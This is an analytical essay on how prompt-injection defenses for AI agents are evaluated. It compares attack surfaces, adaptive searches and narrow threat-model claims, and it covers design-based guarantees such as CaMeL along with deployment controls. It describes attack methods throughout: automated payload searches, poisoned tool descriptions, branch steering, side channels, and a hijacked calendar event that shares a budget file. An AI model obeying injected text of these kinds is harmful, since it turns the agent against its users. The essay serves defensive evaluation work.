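Testing more surfaces wouldn't have changed the verdict where the search succeeded in nearly every case. An attacker who beats spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99% of cases through AgentDojo's placeholders has refuted the claim that spotlighting stops prompt injection, and success through a memo field would add little. Surfaces matter more where the search failed, as it did within 800 queries in 53% of cases with spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the attack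 might have succeeded through another surface or with a longer search on the same one. Developers have the best grounds for claiming robustness when their agents resist a strong payload search, so those agents' untested surfaces deserve the most attention.

An attacker who can write to both an email and a calendar entry will choose between them, so the argument for adapting the payload extends in principle to adapting the surface. However, this study doesn't support that extension empirically. A thorough search through one surface would be enough if a model responded to a sentence the same way wherever it appeared and its defenses inspected all text equally. Other researchers have tested whether this is true by moving the same payload between surfaces.

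Attack research helps little with the comparison because researchers tend to study one route at a time. *IterInject* (2026), for example, cites separate papers on attacks through emails, retrieved documents, tools and the formatting of chat messages. Debenedetti and colleagues, however, sometimes count an AgentDojo case as a success if any of several attacks works, which is the rule that any-surface ASR uses.

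In this view, the surfaces a red team must test also depend on the threat model. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an attack outside a defense's stated threat model may be valuable research, but it doesn't break the defense. If a developer claims only that strangers can't hijack an assistant by email, a successful attack through a tool description doesn't refute that claim, though it would refute a broader claim that the assistant resists prompt injection.

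### A claim that tests can only refute

No finite test can prove a claim about all attackers. A red team could try every surface and still miss a payload that works, so critics can fairly ask what testing twelve surfaces achieves over testing one.

Nasr and colleagues hold that experiments can't prove a defense is robust, and that the most an evaluator can do is try hard to break it and fail. Carlini and colleagues take the same position in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, where they ask defenders to state their claims precisely enough for an experiment to contradict them. A robustness claim therefore remains a conjecture however many attacks fail, and a single successful attack refutes it.

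Cryptography relies on conjectures too. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on factoring large numbers being hard, which nobody has proved. People trust RSA because mathematicians have spent decades trying to factor such numbers efficiently and have published their failures. Cryptographers can also often prove that breaking a system would require solving a particular hard problem, so attackers know where to concentrate. The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked had no comparable proof or record of failed attacks. In the AgentDojo tests, the median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense.

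How strongly a failed attack supports the conjecture depends on how hard the attacker tried and which surface they attacked. Ten thousand failed payloads in emails are some evidence about emails, but they are evidence about the memo field only if the agent treats the two alike. The easiest way to check that is to attack the memo field.

Under this view, testing every surface means running an adaptive search on each one, which multiplies the work. A tester who tried one published template in all 36 placements would cover every surface but still repeat the mistake of relying on a static attack.

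## The case for claims limited to a stated attacker

An adaptive search on every surface takes a lot of work, and even a red team that completes one can't confirm that no attack works. Some researchers and developers therefore state a threat model and claim nothing about attackers outside it. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. On this view, a true and clearly labeled claim about one specific case is worth more than a broad claim that nobody can check.

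### What a buyer needs to know

A company choosing an agent wants to know how much harm attacks will do in its own deployment. For a year of use, the expected loss is roughly

loss = Σₛ nₛ · aₛ · dₛ,

where nₛ is the number of attacks that arrive through surface s, aₛ is the attack success rate on that surface, and dₛ is the average damage from a success.

Suppose the payment assistant receives 500 malicious emails a year and 0.2% of them work, causing one wrong payment a year. Suppose also that a supplier's tool description is poisoned once in twenty years and that the attack then works 60% of the time, which averages 0.03 successes a year. The tool description is the weaker surface, but email causes about 33 times as many successful attacks. If every success costs the same, a company that looked only at the worst-surface ASR of 60% would spend its money defending the wrong surface. If a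 poisoned description exposes all the unpaid invoices and costs a hundred times as much as one wrong payment, the tool description becomes the larger risk.

The developer can measure aₛ but not nₛ or dₛ, which depend on the company's mail filter, suppliers and payment limits. The company can put an ASR for email into the formula, but not a statement that the agent "resists prompt injection".

The formula also shows a weakness in the argument for narrow claims. The company needs a value of aₛ for every surface its agent reads, and it can't assume a missing value is zero. A claim about email alone is enough only if email is the agent's only source of outside text.

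Narrowing the surface does not make a claim provable, so "no email can redirect a payment" is still a conjecture. Testers can establish how often a particular set of templates, or a particular search with 200 tries, succeeded, and another team can repeat the experiment. The most defensible narrow claims therefore describe an attack that somebody ran, and readers have to judge how closely it resembles the attacks they expect.

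### A defense tested only against static attacks

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, follow this rule closely. They train a model to act as though an injection were absent. A frozen copy of the model invents tool-use tasks, solves them, and writes injections to hide in the tool outputs. A second copy then trains on those tasks, half the time with the injections in place. For each token, training reduces

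D_KL(q ‖ p),

where q is the frozen copy's prediction after the clean text and p is the second copy's prediction after the text it was given. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree. The model thus learns to make the same next move whether or not someone has tampered with the tool output.

On Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, the training cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell only slightly, from 84.5% to 83.5%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside text also contains instructions the agent should follow, the ASR fell from 53.4% to 1.6%.

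Dhouib and colleagues state that these figures apply to an attacker who controls what one or more tools return and chooses where to place the payload, but can't change the system prompt or the user's request or see the model's internals. The attack is also static. Their formal setup treats tool outputs as the only untrusted text, so the claim doesn't cover a tool description written by a hostile supplier.

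Dhouib and colleagues did try an adaptive attack. Using its published code and settings, they ran PISmith, a program that improves its injections by trial and error against a particular model. For most combinations of model and defense, the program never received any reward, so it had no signal for improving its injections. They write that a failed optimization run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", leave the runs out of their results, and call the question open.

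Their own comparison with SecAlign++, an earlier training method, shows why this restraint was right. SecAlign++ reached an ASR of 1.1% in their tests on the same model and benchmark. It comes from the paper that introduced MetaSecAlign, a defense whose ASR rose from a reported 2% to 96% under Nasr and colleagues' search. The models and the amount of training differ, so that result can't be used to estimate a figure for RAISED. But it shows that a defense with an ASR near 1% against static attacks can still fail almost completely against an attacker who adapts.

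The static figure is still useful because the payment assistant will probably meet many static attackers, such as people who send the same template to thousands of agents and hope that a few will obey. The figure is much less reassuring for a company that a skilled attacker has reason to target.

### A defense tested with the surface held fixed

Liang, Hu and colleagues test a more capable attacker and hold a different part of the attack constant. Their defense, described in *SIEVE* (2026), checks each tool call before the agent makes it. A language model first reads the user's request and the list of tools, then produces a graph of the expected calls and where each argument should come from. If a call matches the graph, ordinary code lets it through. If it doesn't match, or the code can't determine whether it does, a language model judges whether the user's task requires the call. SIEVE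 combines that judgment with scores for relevance, source and risk, then approves the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The main test used 320 attacks from AgentLure, a benchmark that sorts attacks into eight "vectors". Liang and colleagues report both the average ASR and a W-ASR, which they define as the highest ASR on any of the eight vectors.

| Defense | Average ASR | W-ASR | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
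|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| IPIGuard | 2.81% | 10.0% | 42.5% |
| DRIFT | 6.56% | 15.0% | 82.5% |
| SIEVE | 5.94% | 17.5% | 97.5% |
| ARGUS | 9.69% | 20.0% | 90.0% |

SIEVE does slightly better than DRIFT on average but slightly worse on the worst vector, so a single figure would have hidden that the ranking depends on the attacker.

W-ASR resembles a worst-surface ASR but isn't quite the same, because only some vectors are surfaces, such as memory and skill documents. Others describe what the attacker manipulates, such as a tool call's argument or a condition in the agent's reasoning. A high ASR on one vector may therefore reflect the kind of trick as much as where the attacker put it.

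In the adaptive test, Liang and colleagues gave a second model, Kimi K2.6, the user's task, the original payload, SIEVE's scoring rules and decision threshold, and a record of how SIEVE had handled the original. Kimi rewrote each payload once and could change the wording but not the surface or the attacker's intended action. The average ASR rose from 5.94% (19 successes) to 7.5% (24 successes), and the W-ASR rose from 17.5% to 22.5%.

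Liang and colleagues call this a limited loss "under this setting", and the setting is narrow. It allowed the attacker one rewrite, compared with the hundreds of queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed, and kept the attacker on the assigned surface. Rewriting added 1.6 percentage points to the average. An attacker who kept the original wording but always used the worst vector would have gone from 5.94% to 17.5%, a gain of 11.6 points. The tricks differ between vectors, so choosing a surface can't account for the whole gain. Even so, choosing the surface looks more valuable to an attacker than one rewrite.

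The study's account of its 19 successful attacks may be its most useful part for a buyer. Seventeen came through handoffs, skills and workflows, where the agent is supposed to follow outside instructions. In all 19, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task set out in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced the genuine content. In one case, the user asked the agent to do the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting", which the attacker had changed to an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. The agent could not see what the event had originally said. These attacks pose little risk to a company whose staff never delegate in this way, but a company whose staff do so every day should expect a higher attack success rate than the study's 5.94%.

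### What developers publish

Developers were using limited threat models before these papers. An early example, which the blogger Simon Willison (2025) highlighted in January 2025, came from a team at Google DeepMind. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test of an assistant that can read and send email. The assistant's conversation history contains a private detail, such as a passport number, and the user asks it to summarize the latest message. The attacker wrote that message and succeeds if the assistant sends the private detail to the attacker's address.

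This covers one surface, one kind of request and one attacker goal. Within those limits, though, the search is hard to fault for effort. Google describes three automated attacks:

- In the actor-critic attack, a model proposes payloads, receives an estimate of how likely each is to succeed, and revises them.
- In the beam-search attack, software adds random tokens to a plain request for the data and keeps those that raise the probability of success.
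- In the third attack, an adapted version of a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the software searches over ordinary language and sees only the assistant's replies.

The first two use probabilities that an outsider normally couldn't see, which gives the attacker an advantage. But Google also measures each payload over many conversation histories that the attacker hasn't read, which makes the attacker's job harder because the payload has to extract a secret without naming it.

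Google presents the framework partly as a way to track improvement, and a narrow test suits that purpose well. If the surface and the goal stay the same from one model to the next, a change in the ASR reflects the model or the strength of the search. The same test is an incomplete estimate of "the risk from prompt injection attacks", the title's phrase, because it leaves out calendar entries, web pages and tool descriptions. In a later post about its Workspace products, Google acknowledges that attackers can plant instructions in the tools a model uses as well as in its data, and describes indirect injection as a problem with no one-time solution.

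Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes about its testing of each new model, give separate figures for attacks on agents in different settings. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by surface, by number of attempts and by whether extra safeguards were on. "Surface" here means a setting such as coding or operating a graphical interface. Each setting contains several surfaces in the narrower sense, since a coding agent reads source files, documentation and error messages.

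The table adds two results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result, and Schneier gives the result on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm.

| Model | Setting | Size of test | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 1 attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
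| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |

Anthropic could truthfully have said that no injection defeated Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts, or that attackers defeated it in more than three-quarters of cases. A company that wants a coding assistant needs the 0% figure, while one that wants an agent to operate its desktop software needs the 57.1% figure, and an average of the two would mislead both companies.

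The number of attempts matters almost as much as the setting. According to figures Schneier gives, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If every case had the same 3.1% chance on every attempt, the second figure would be about 38%, so some cases must be much easier than others. If a developer published only the 3.1%, readers couldn't work out the 20.0%.

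Anthropic also limits its claims about jailbreaks, but by severity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and its card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same. This is the result of a search, and it does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. Its value depends on how hard people searched, which a reader can learn only from the detailed sections of the cards.

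### How the limits get lost

Critics of narrow claims object that few people read the detailed sections of a report. They describe a developer who tests a few surfaces, states the limits deep in the report, and then repeats the result without mentioning those limits.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026 shows how quickly a claim can lose its stated limits. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation reported in the card, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same day, describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". That description doesn't mention tests or settings, although the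 post does direct readers to the card.

Two months earlier, Anthropic's Boris Cherny had called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026). Cherny cited evaluations and red teaming but conceded that the result was "a bit buried" in the system card. After no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, The Decoder's headline said that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem, though it kept the qualifier "browser-based". The article also reports the 2.0% from Gray Swan's more general test.

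Researchers shorten their claims too. Dhouib and colleagues mention tool responses in their abstract but not that the attacks were static. Liang and colleagues report the 5.94% in their abstract but not the 17.5%.

The second part of the objection is that attackers have no reason to stay within a threat model, so nₛ in the expected-loss formula isn't fixed. Suppose the payment assistant's developer stops every malicious email, and a tenth of the 500 attackers switch to calendar invitations, which nobody tested and which work 5% of the time. The claim about email is still true, but the company now suffers 2.5 wrong payments a year, up from one.

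Defenders of narrow claims can answer much of this by changing the form of the report. A developer can give the result for each surface next to the attack that produced it, and can list the surfaces that nobody attacked. For the payment assistant, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Input | Attack | Attempts per case | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Automated search against the current filter | 200 | 2% |
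| Web page | Published templates | 1 | 0% |
| Calendar entry | None | None | Not tested |
| Transfer memo | None | None | Not tested |
| Tool description | None | None | Not tested |

A reader can see that the 0% for web pages comes from a much weaker attack than the 2% for email, so it isn't evidence that web pages are safer. The developer can also put the limits in the headline: "2% by email after 200 attempts; three of five inputs untested." A journalist could quote that in full, and could shorten it only on purpose.

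Listing untested inputs gives attackers a hint. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the hint should be of little help to a skilled attacker, though it may save a careless one some time. The greater obstacle to listing them is probably commercial. A developer who admits to three untested inputs looks worse than a competitor who says nothing, even if the competitor tested less.

A common test reduces that disadvantage because it sets the same limits for everyone. On the Gray Swan benchmark, readers can compare Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Government evaluators already contribute to such tests. *Gray Swan*, a public profile of the firm, describes a separate Agent Red Teaming benchmark that the firm maintains with the UK AI Security Institute, and an adaptive attack tool called Shade. According to the profile, Gray Swan and Anthropic found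 and corrected grading errors in the benchmark, so even a shared figure needs a note of which version produced it. If an evaluator of this kind published a standard list of inputs, with a space for "not tested", readers could see when a report left an input out.

A buyer can act on such a list, although the list itself can't stop an attack through the calendar. The buyer can disconnect the calendar, hide transfer memos from the assistant, and require a person to approve every change to a tool description. The narrow claim is then a much closer match for the agent the buyer runs. If the buyer needs those inputs, it has to test them itself or ask the developer to.

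## The case for guarantees by design instead of attack search

Some researchers want to make most of this testing unnecessary by building agents that don't let outside text determine their actions. Suppose an agent works out its list of tool calls, A, from the user's request r alone, so that A = f(r). A doesn't depend on the payload c, so no wording of c can add a call to the list. If the attacker's goal needs a call that isn't on the list, then y(j, s, p, c, t) = 0 for every payload, position and number of attempts, and nobody has to search C.

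Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the more general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for more limited agents that can.

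### One email task in CaMeL

In 2025, AgentDojo lead author Debenedetti and a team at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces how CaMeL handles a user's simple request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model, which sees the request but no outside text, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder there.
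2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model and asks for an email address. This model has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable that the planning model can refer to by name but never reads.
4. The interpreter tags the variable with its source. The address came from an untrusted email, so it is untrusted too.
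5. Before each call, the interpreter checks a set of rules. These let the program read email freely but send it only to a trusted recipient. If the user's policy doesn't list the address, the assistant asks the user to approve the message.

Suppose a stranger wrote that email and hid an instruction in it to forward the user's invoices. The quarantined model may obey, but it can only return text in the form of an email address, and the program has no step that forwards invoices. A more effective attack would be to supply a false address for Bob. That has the right form, so the program would continue, and only the rule on recipients could stop the attack.

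Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, without the tags. CaMeL's designers pointed out that a false address would get past his version, and added the tags and rules to catch it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, and the rules are meant to control what happens to that value.

When a rule requires the user's approval, its protection depends on the user judging the request correctly. CaMeL's designers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving requests. In the retreat payment, the amount comes from an email and the account number from a website, so both are untrusted. CaMeL's plan would stop an attacker from adding a second payment, but a false account number could still reach the user as a routine request for approval.

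### Six patterns

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The patterns differ in how much influence they allow injected text to have.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
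| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | What goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles outside text only through named variables, which a quarantined model fills in | The values of the variables |
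| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system turns the user's request into, say, a database query, then deletes the request before the model replies | The query |

If a user asks a plan-then-execute assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, a planted calendar entry can't add a recipient or a second email, but it can rewrite the schedule the boss receives. Map-reduce is stricter. If the user wants this month's invoices sent to accounting, a malicious file can at worst be counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by submitting one.

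### What the newest proofs establish

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that operate a graphical interface, distinguishes two properties. Control-flow integrity means the attacker can't change which calls run, in what order or under what conditions. Data-flow security means the attacker can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch of the plan runs. Separating the two models provides only control-flow integrity, and data-flow security requires further rules, such as CaMeL's.

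Researchers have begun to check such properties with proof software. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. Its central theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that inputs with one label can't change the odds of results that should be independent of them, although they may affect whether the program finishes. The verified interpreter is also the harness that calls the model, so the theorem covers the software that runs the agent.

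Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers noninterference too strict for many useful agents. A scheduling assistant is supposed to tell people when its user is free, even though that is private information and a stranger may be asking. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor on its tool calls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, for all possible secrets u and v,

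an injection lets the attacker tell u from v ⇒ the attacker could also tell u from v through the reference agent.

An injected instruction to send the user's calendar passes this test if the plan already sends the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An instruction to add a password-reset code fails, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", a monitor that withdraws tools. If the monitor permanently withdraws, by the first untrusted read, every tool an injection could call, then every plan is relatively secure whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. An agent that loses its sending tool only after reading an email can leak whatever was already in its memory. The theorem also assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content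 and order of messages but not their timing.

Timing alone can reveal a secret. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection tries to send a secret in its place. The monitor lets the injected call through only if the secret matches the approved text. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier when the two match.

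### The inputs a proof trusts

For the payment assistant, a design like CaMeL treats the email, the calendar entry, the web page and the transfer memo as untrusted. A single security argument then covers every wording and position of an attack in all four, which no red team could do by sampling. The argument doesn't cover inputs that the design treats as trusted.

The user's request is the clearest example of an input the guarantee doesn't cover, because the plan comes from it. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect against jailbreaks or honest mistakes. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a user may paste in text from an attacker's website without realizing what it contains.

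Tool descriptions are a harder case because the planning model has to know what the tools do, so it usually reads text that their suppliers wrote. In a CaMeL-style agent, the altered description in Microsoft's invoice example might lead the planner to write the attacker's steps into the program, and the interpreter would run them unless a data rule blocked them. Dongol's proof doesn't cover this attack because it excludes poisoned tools and planner errors. It also excludes tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker, because the query could carry the user's data.

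Skill documents and long-term memory raise the same problem if the harness loads them into the planner's prompt. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, class stored memory as untrusted, but an agent that saves a line from a stranger's email without its label in effect makes that line trusted. They found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how labels are assigned. They report that FIDES, a 2025 design from another team that also labels data by source, treats data with a missing label as trusted.

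A red team testing such an agent still needs the full list of surfaces, but for each one it checks whether the input carries the right label and whether any of its text can reach the planner. Doing this for a dozen inputs takes much less work than running a dozen adaptive searches.

### Attacks that remain possible

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. These leak information through the program's behavior instead of its messages. In one, the attacker causes an error that occurs or not depending on a secret. CaMeL is also not designed to stop injections that only affect text, such as a planted sentence that makes a summary misleading.

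Foerster and colleagues demonstrated another kind of attack, which they call branch steering. Their agent's plan contains branches for different things that might appear on the screen, and a quarantined model identifies which one is there. A deceptive element on a web page can make that model misidentify what is there, which sends the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. The attacker can choose among the planned actions but can't add new ones. Two extra checks, one against the page's underlying code and one by a second model, did not eliminate the vulnerability. The researchers had left out CaMeL's data rules because a click at a screen position has no fixed meaning for a rule to check.

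Adaptive attacks on wording have done less well against these designs than against the prompt-level defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, let a model rewrite each injection up to six times, with feedback only on how often it succeeded. They tested several designs that restrict an agent's actions:

- DRIFT plans ahead but uses a language model to judge departures from the plan. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% with the static attack to 6.4% with the adaptive one.
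- Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. The adaptive attack reached 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini.
- CaMeL and ROPE both track where data came from. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording can't defeat either one as long as its policies are correct. Several of them also designed ROPE.

Narisetty and colleagues also attacked Progent, by disguising the malicious action as something already authorized. On a small open model, Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the disguised attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because they used a single handwritten template that may have been less persuasive to the agent. Their company is also building products on this kind of defense.

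### The cost in completed tasks

The drawbacks of CaMeL's guarantee look moderate on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from CaMeL's designers showing that the agent completed 77% of tasks with the defense, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. In later tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defense on four of five models. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points.

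The results are much worse when the agent can't know all the steps at the start. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. All 60 of the tasks in their own benchmark are of this kind. With GPT-4o as the agent, they found:

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
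| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Its ASR of 0% therefore means little here because, as Dongol remarks, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure. The benchmark contains only the tasks that suit CaMeL least, so these results don't predict how it would do on a normal mix of requests. DRIFT's lead author also led this study.

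### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

These results support the main objection to guarantees by design. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which presents an automated attack on agents, acknowledges that plan-then-execute designs fall outside its threat model, but argues that they give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. People often want an assistant to read something before deciding what to do.

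One reply is that a planner can prepare for several possibilities. Suppose the user says, "Read this email, and if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar." The planner can write both branches in advance and let the quarantined model answer yes or no. An attacker could then cause an unwanted calendar entry but nothing else.

Foerster and colleagues took this approach to desktop software, where it seemed least likely to work. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation, the isolated agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. Achieving the 57% rate in practice would require a way to recognize the successful attempt. The isolated agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one, while a version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6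 times as many.

Branches can't help when the outside text names the action, as when a user asks the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list. Defenders of these designs can argue that such requests are dangerous for any agent. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defense, the static attack that Ma and colleagues used succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the outside text determined the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in two groups of more precise requests. A malicious item on a to-do list looks like every other item, so a filter has little to detect. All 19 attacks that got past SIEVE were also of this type.

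The remaining option is to ask the user before each such action, which brings back the problem of users tiring of the requests. The objection therefore seems right about a general assistant whose users delegate freely. It is much weaker for an agent with a narrow job, such as sorting invoices, because its developer can list the useful actions in advance.

### Limits outside the model

A company that needs the more flexible agent can still limit what a hijacked one can do. In the expected-loss formula, Σₛ nₛ · aₛ · dₛ, this reduces the damage dₛ but not the success rate aₛ. If the bank caps the payment assistant's transfers at $500 a day, an attacker can't steal more than that in a day, whether the payload arrives in an email or a tool description. The limit holds even for surfaces nobody thought to test, as long as the agent can't change it.

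NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends controls of this kind, based on six months of attacks by the company's red team on several agents. The team regularly got past system prompts that forbade risky behavior and second models that reviewed commands. It recommends that companies:

- restrict each agent to named users and give it no more access than the person using it has;
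- avoid command-line tools, or run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permitted commands;
- block all outgoing network connections except those the agent's tasks require;
- keep passwords and access keys where the agent can't read them, and issue short-lived ones for single tasks.

The sandbox should also control where the agent can write. An agent with no command line can still edit a configuration or skill file that another program later runs.

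These controls work best together. Where a company had restricted network connections, NVIDIA's team had to do everything through the agent, which made the team's attacks slower and less reliable. But when keys were still in the agent's environment, the team could often get the agent to reveal them in the chat. Outside limits also can't prevent misuse of access the agent needs for its job. For example, an assistant with permission to pay a $400 deposit can still pay it into the wrong account.

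## Whether the surface changes the verdict

A red team could test just one surface if agents treated a sentence the same way wherever it appeared. Two studies from 2026 tested this by placing the same payload on different surfaces while keeping the user's task, the attacker's goal and the agent the same. Both found that the surface matters a great deal for some models. They also found that it matters little for others, and that the payload hardly worked on any surface against some current models.

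### The same bytes in two places

Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models in AgentDojo's four simulated settings, giving each agent a tool that the attacker controlled. For each attack case, they ran the agent once with the payload at the end of the tool's output and once with the same bytes at the end of the tool's description. All the payloads came from one template, a warning that the tool's results will be corrupted unless the agent first completes an extra step, which is the attacker's goal. The table shows rounded averages over the four settings, based on 6,830 runs.

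| Model | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9% | 75% |
| Ministral-3B | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral-Small | 32% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 49% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 7% |
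| Mistral-Large | 62% | 54% |

A buyer who saw only the tool-output results would rank Gemini-3-Flash second of the 13 models, with a rate of 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 twelfth, with 54.9%. On tool descriptions, Gemini-3-Flash comes last, with 74.6%, and GPT-4.1 third, with 6.8%.

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order when the attack moved from outputs to descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so the ranking for outputs gave almost no information about the ranking for descriptions. The share of swaps ranged from 38.5% in the travel setting to 57.7% in the workplace setting.

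This measure counts a swap between near-equals, such as Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B on tool outputs, the same as a swap between models that are far apart. A few extreme models also have a lot of influence on it. By calculation from the published rates, Gemini-3-Flash alone accounts for 11 of the 35 swaps. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (35%) still change order, so the ranking remains unstable, but less so.

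Averaged over all models, attacks succeeded in 37.5% of cases through tool outputs and 31.5% through tool descriptions, and nine of the 13 models did worse on outputs. Sakib and colleagues confirmed with a regression that the effect of the surface depends on the model. They also found that models differed even more in which attacker goals they carried out, so a narrow test can miss attacker goals as well as surfaces.

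Tool descriptions also reach the model more reliably than tool outputs, because a description is in the context from the start, while an agent sees a tool's output only after calling the tool. The published rates include every run, so some of the low rates for outputs may come from runs in which the agent never called the tool. Missed calls can't explain GPT-4.1's result, because the model had the description in its context in every run and seldom obeyed it.

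### How much a single surface misses

A change in ranking doesn't show how far off a single ASR is. To measure this, Sakib and colleagues took the higher of a model's two rates in each setting, averaged these over the settings, and subtracted the average rate for tool outputs. The mean gap was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4.

Gemini-3-Flash, with a gap of 65.8 points, and GPT-5.4, with a gap of 29.4, account for the difference between those figures. Without Gemini-3-Flash the mean gap falls to 4.4 points, and without either model it falls to 2.1. Even 2.1 may be slightly too high, because taking the larger of two noisy rates tends to overstate the true maximum. So for most of these models, a developer who tested only tool outputs would have published roughly the right worst-case figure for the two surfaces.

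The two exceptions were the models that looked safest on tool outputs. A company that accepted models with an ASR of 10% or less on tool outputs would have accepted only GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, and both exceeded 10% on tool descriptions. With a limit of 20%, it would also have accepted Ministral-3B, which stayed just under the limit on both surfaces. Three models are too few to establish a rule. But a model that exceeds the limit on the tested surface has already failed, so testing another surface can change the decision only for a model that passed.

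### Whether the weak surface stays the same

Testing would take less work if each model had a stable weak surface that a red team could find once and attack from then on. Sakib and colleagues checked for this by identifying each model's weaker surface in three AgentDojo settings and then attacking through that surface in the fourth. They held back each setting in turn, which gave 52 predictions.

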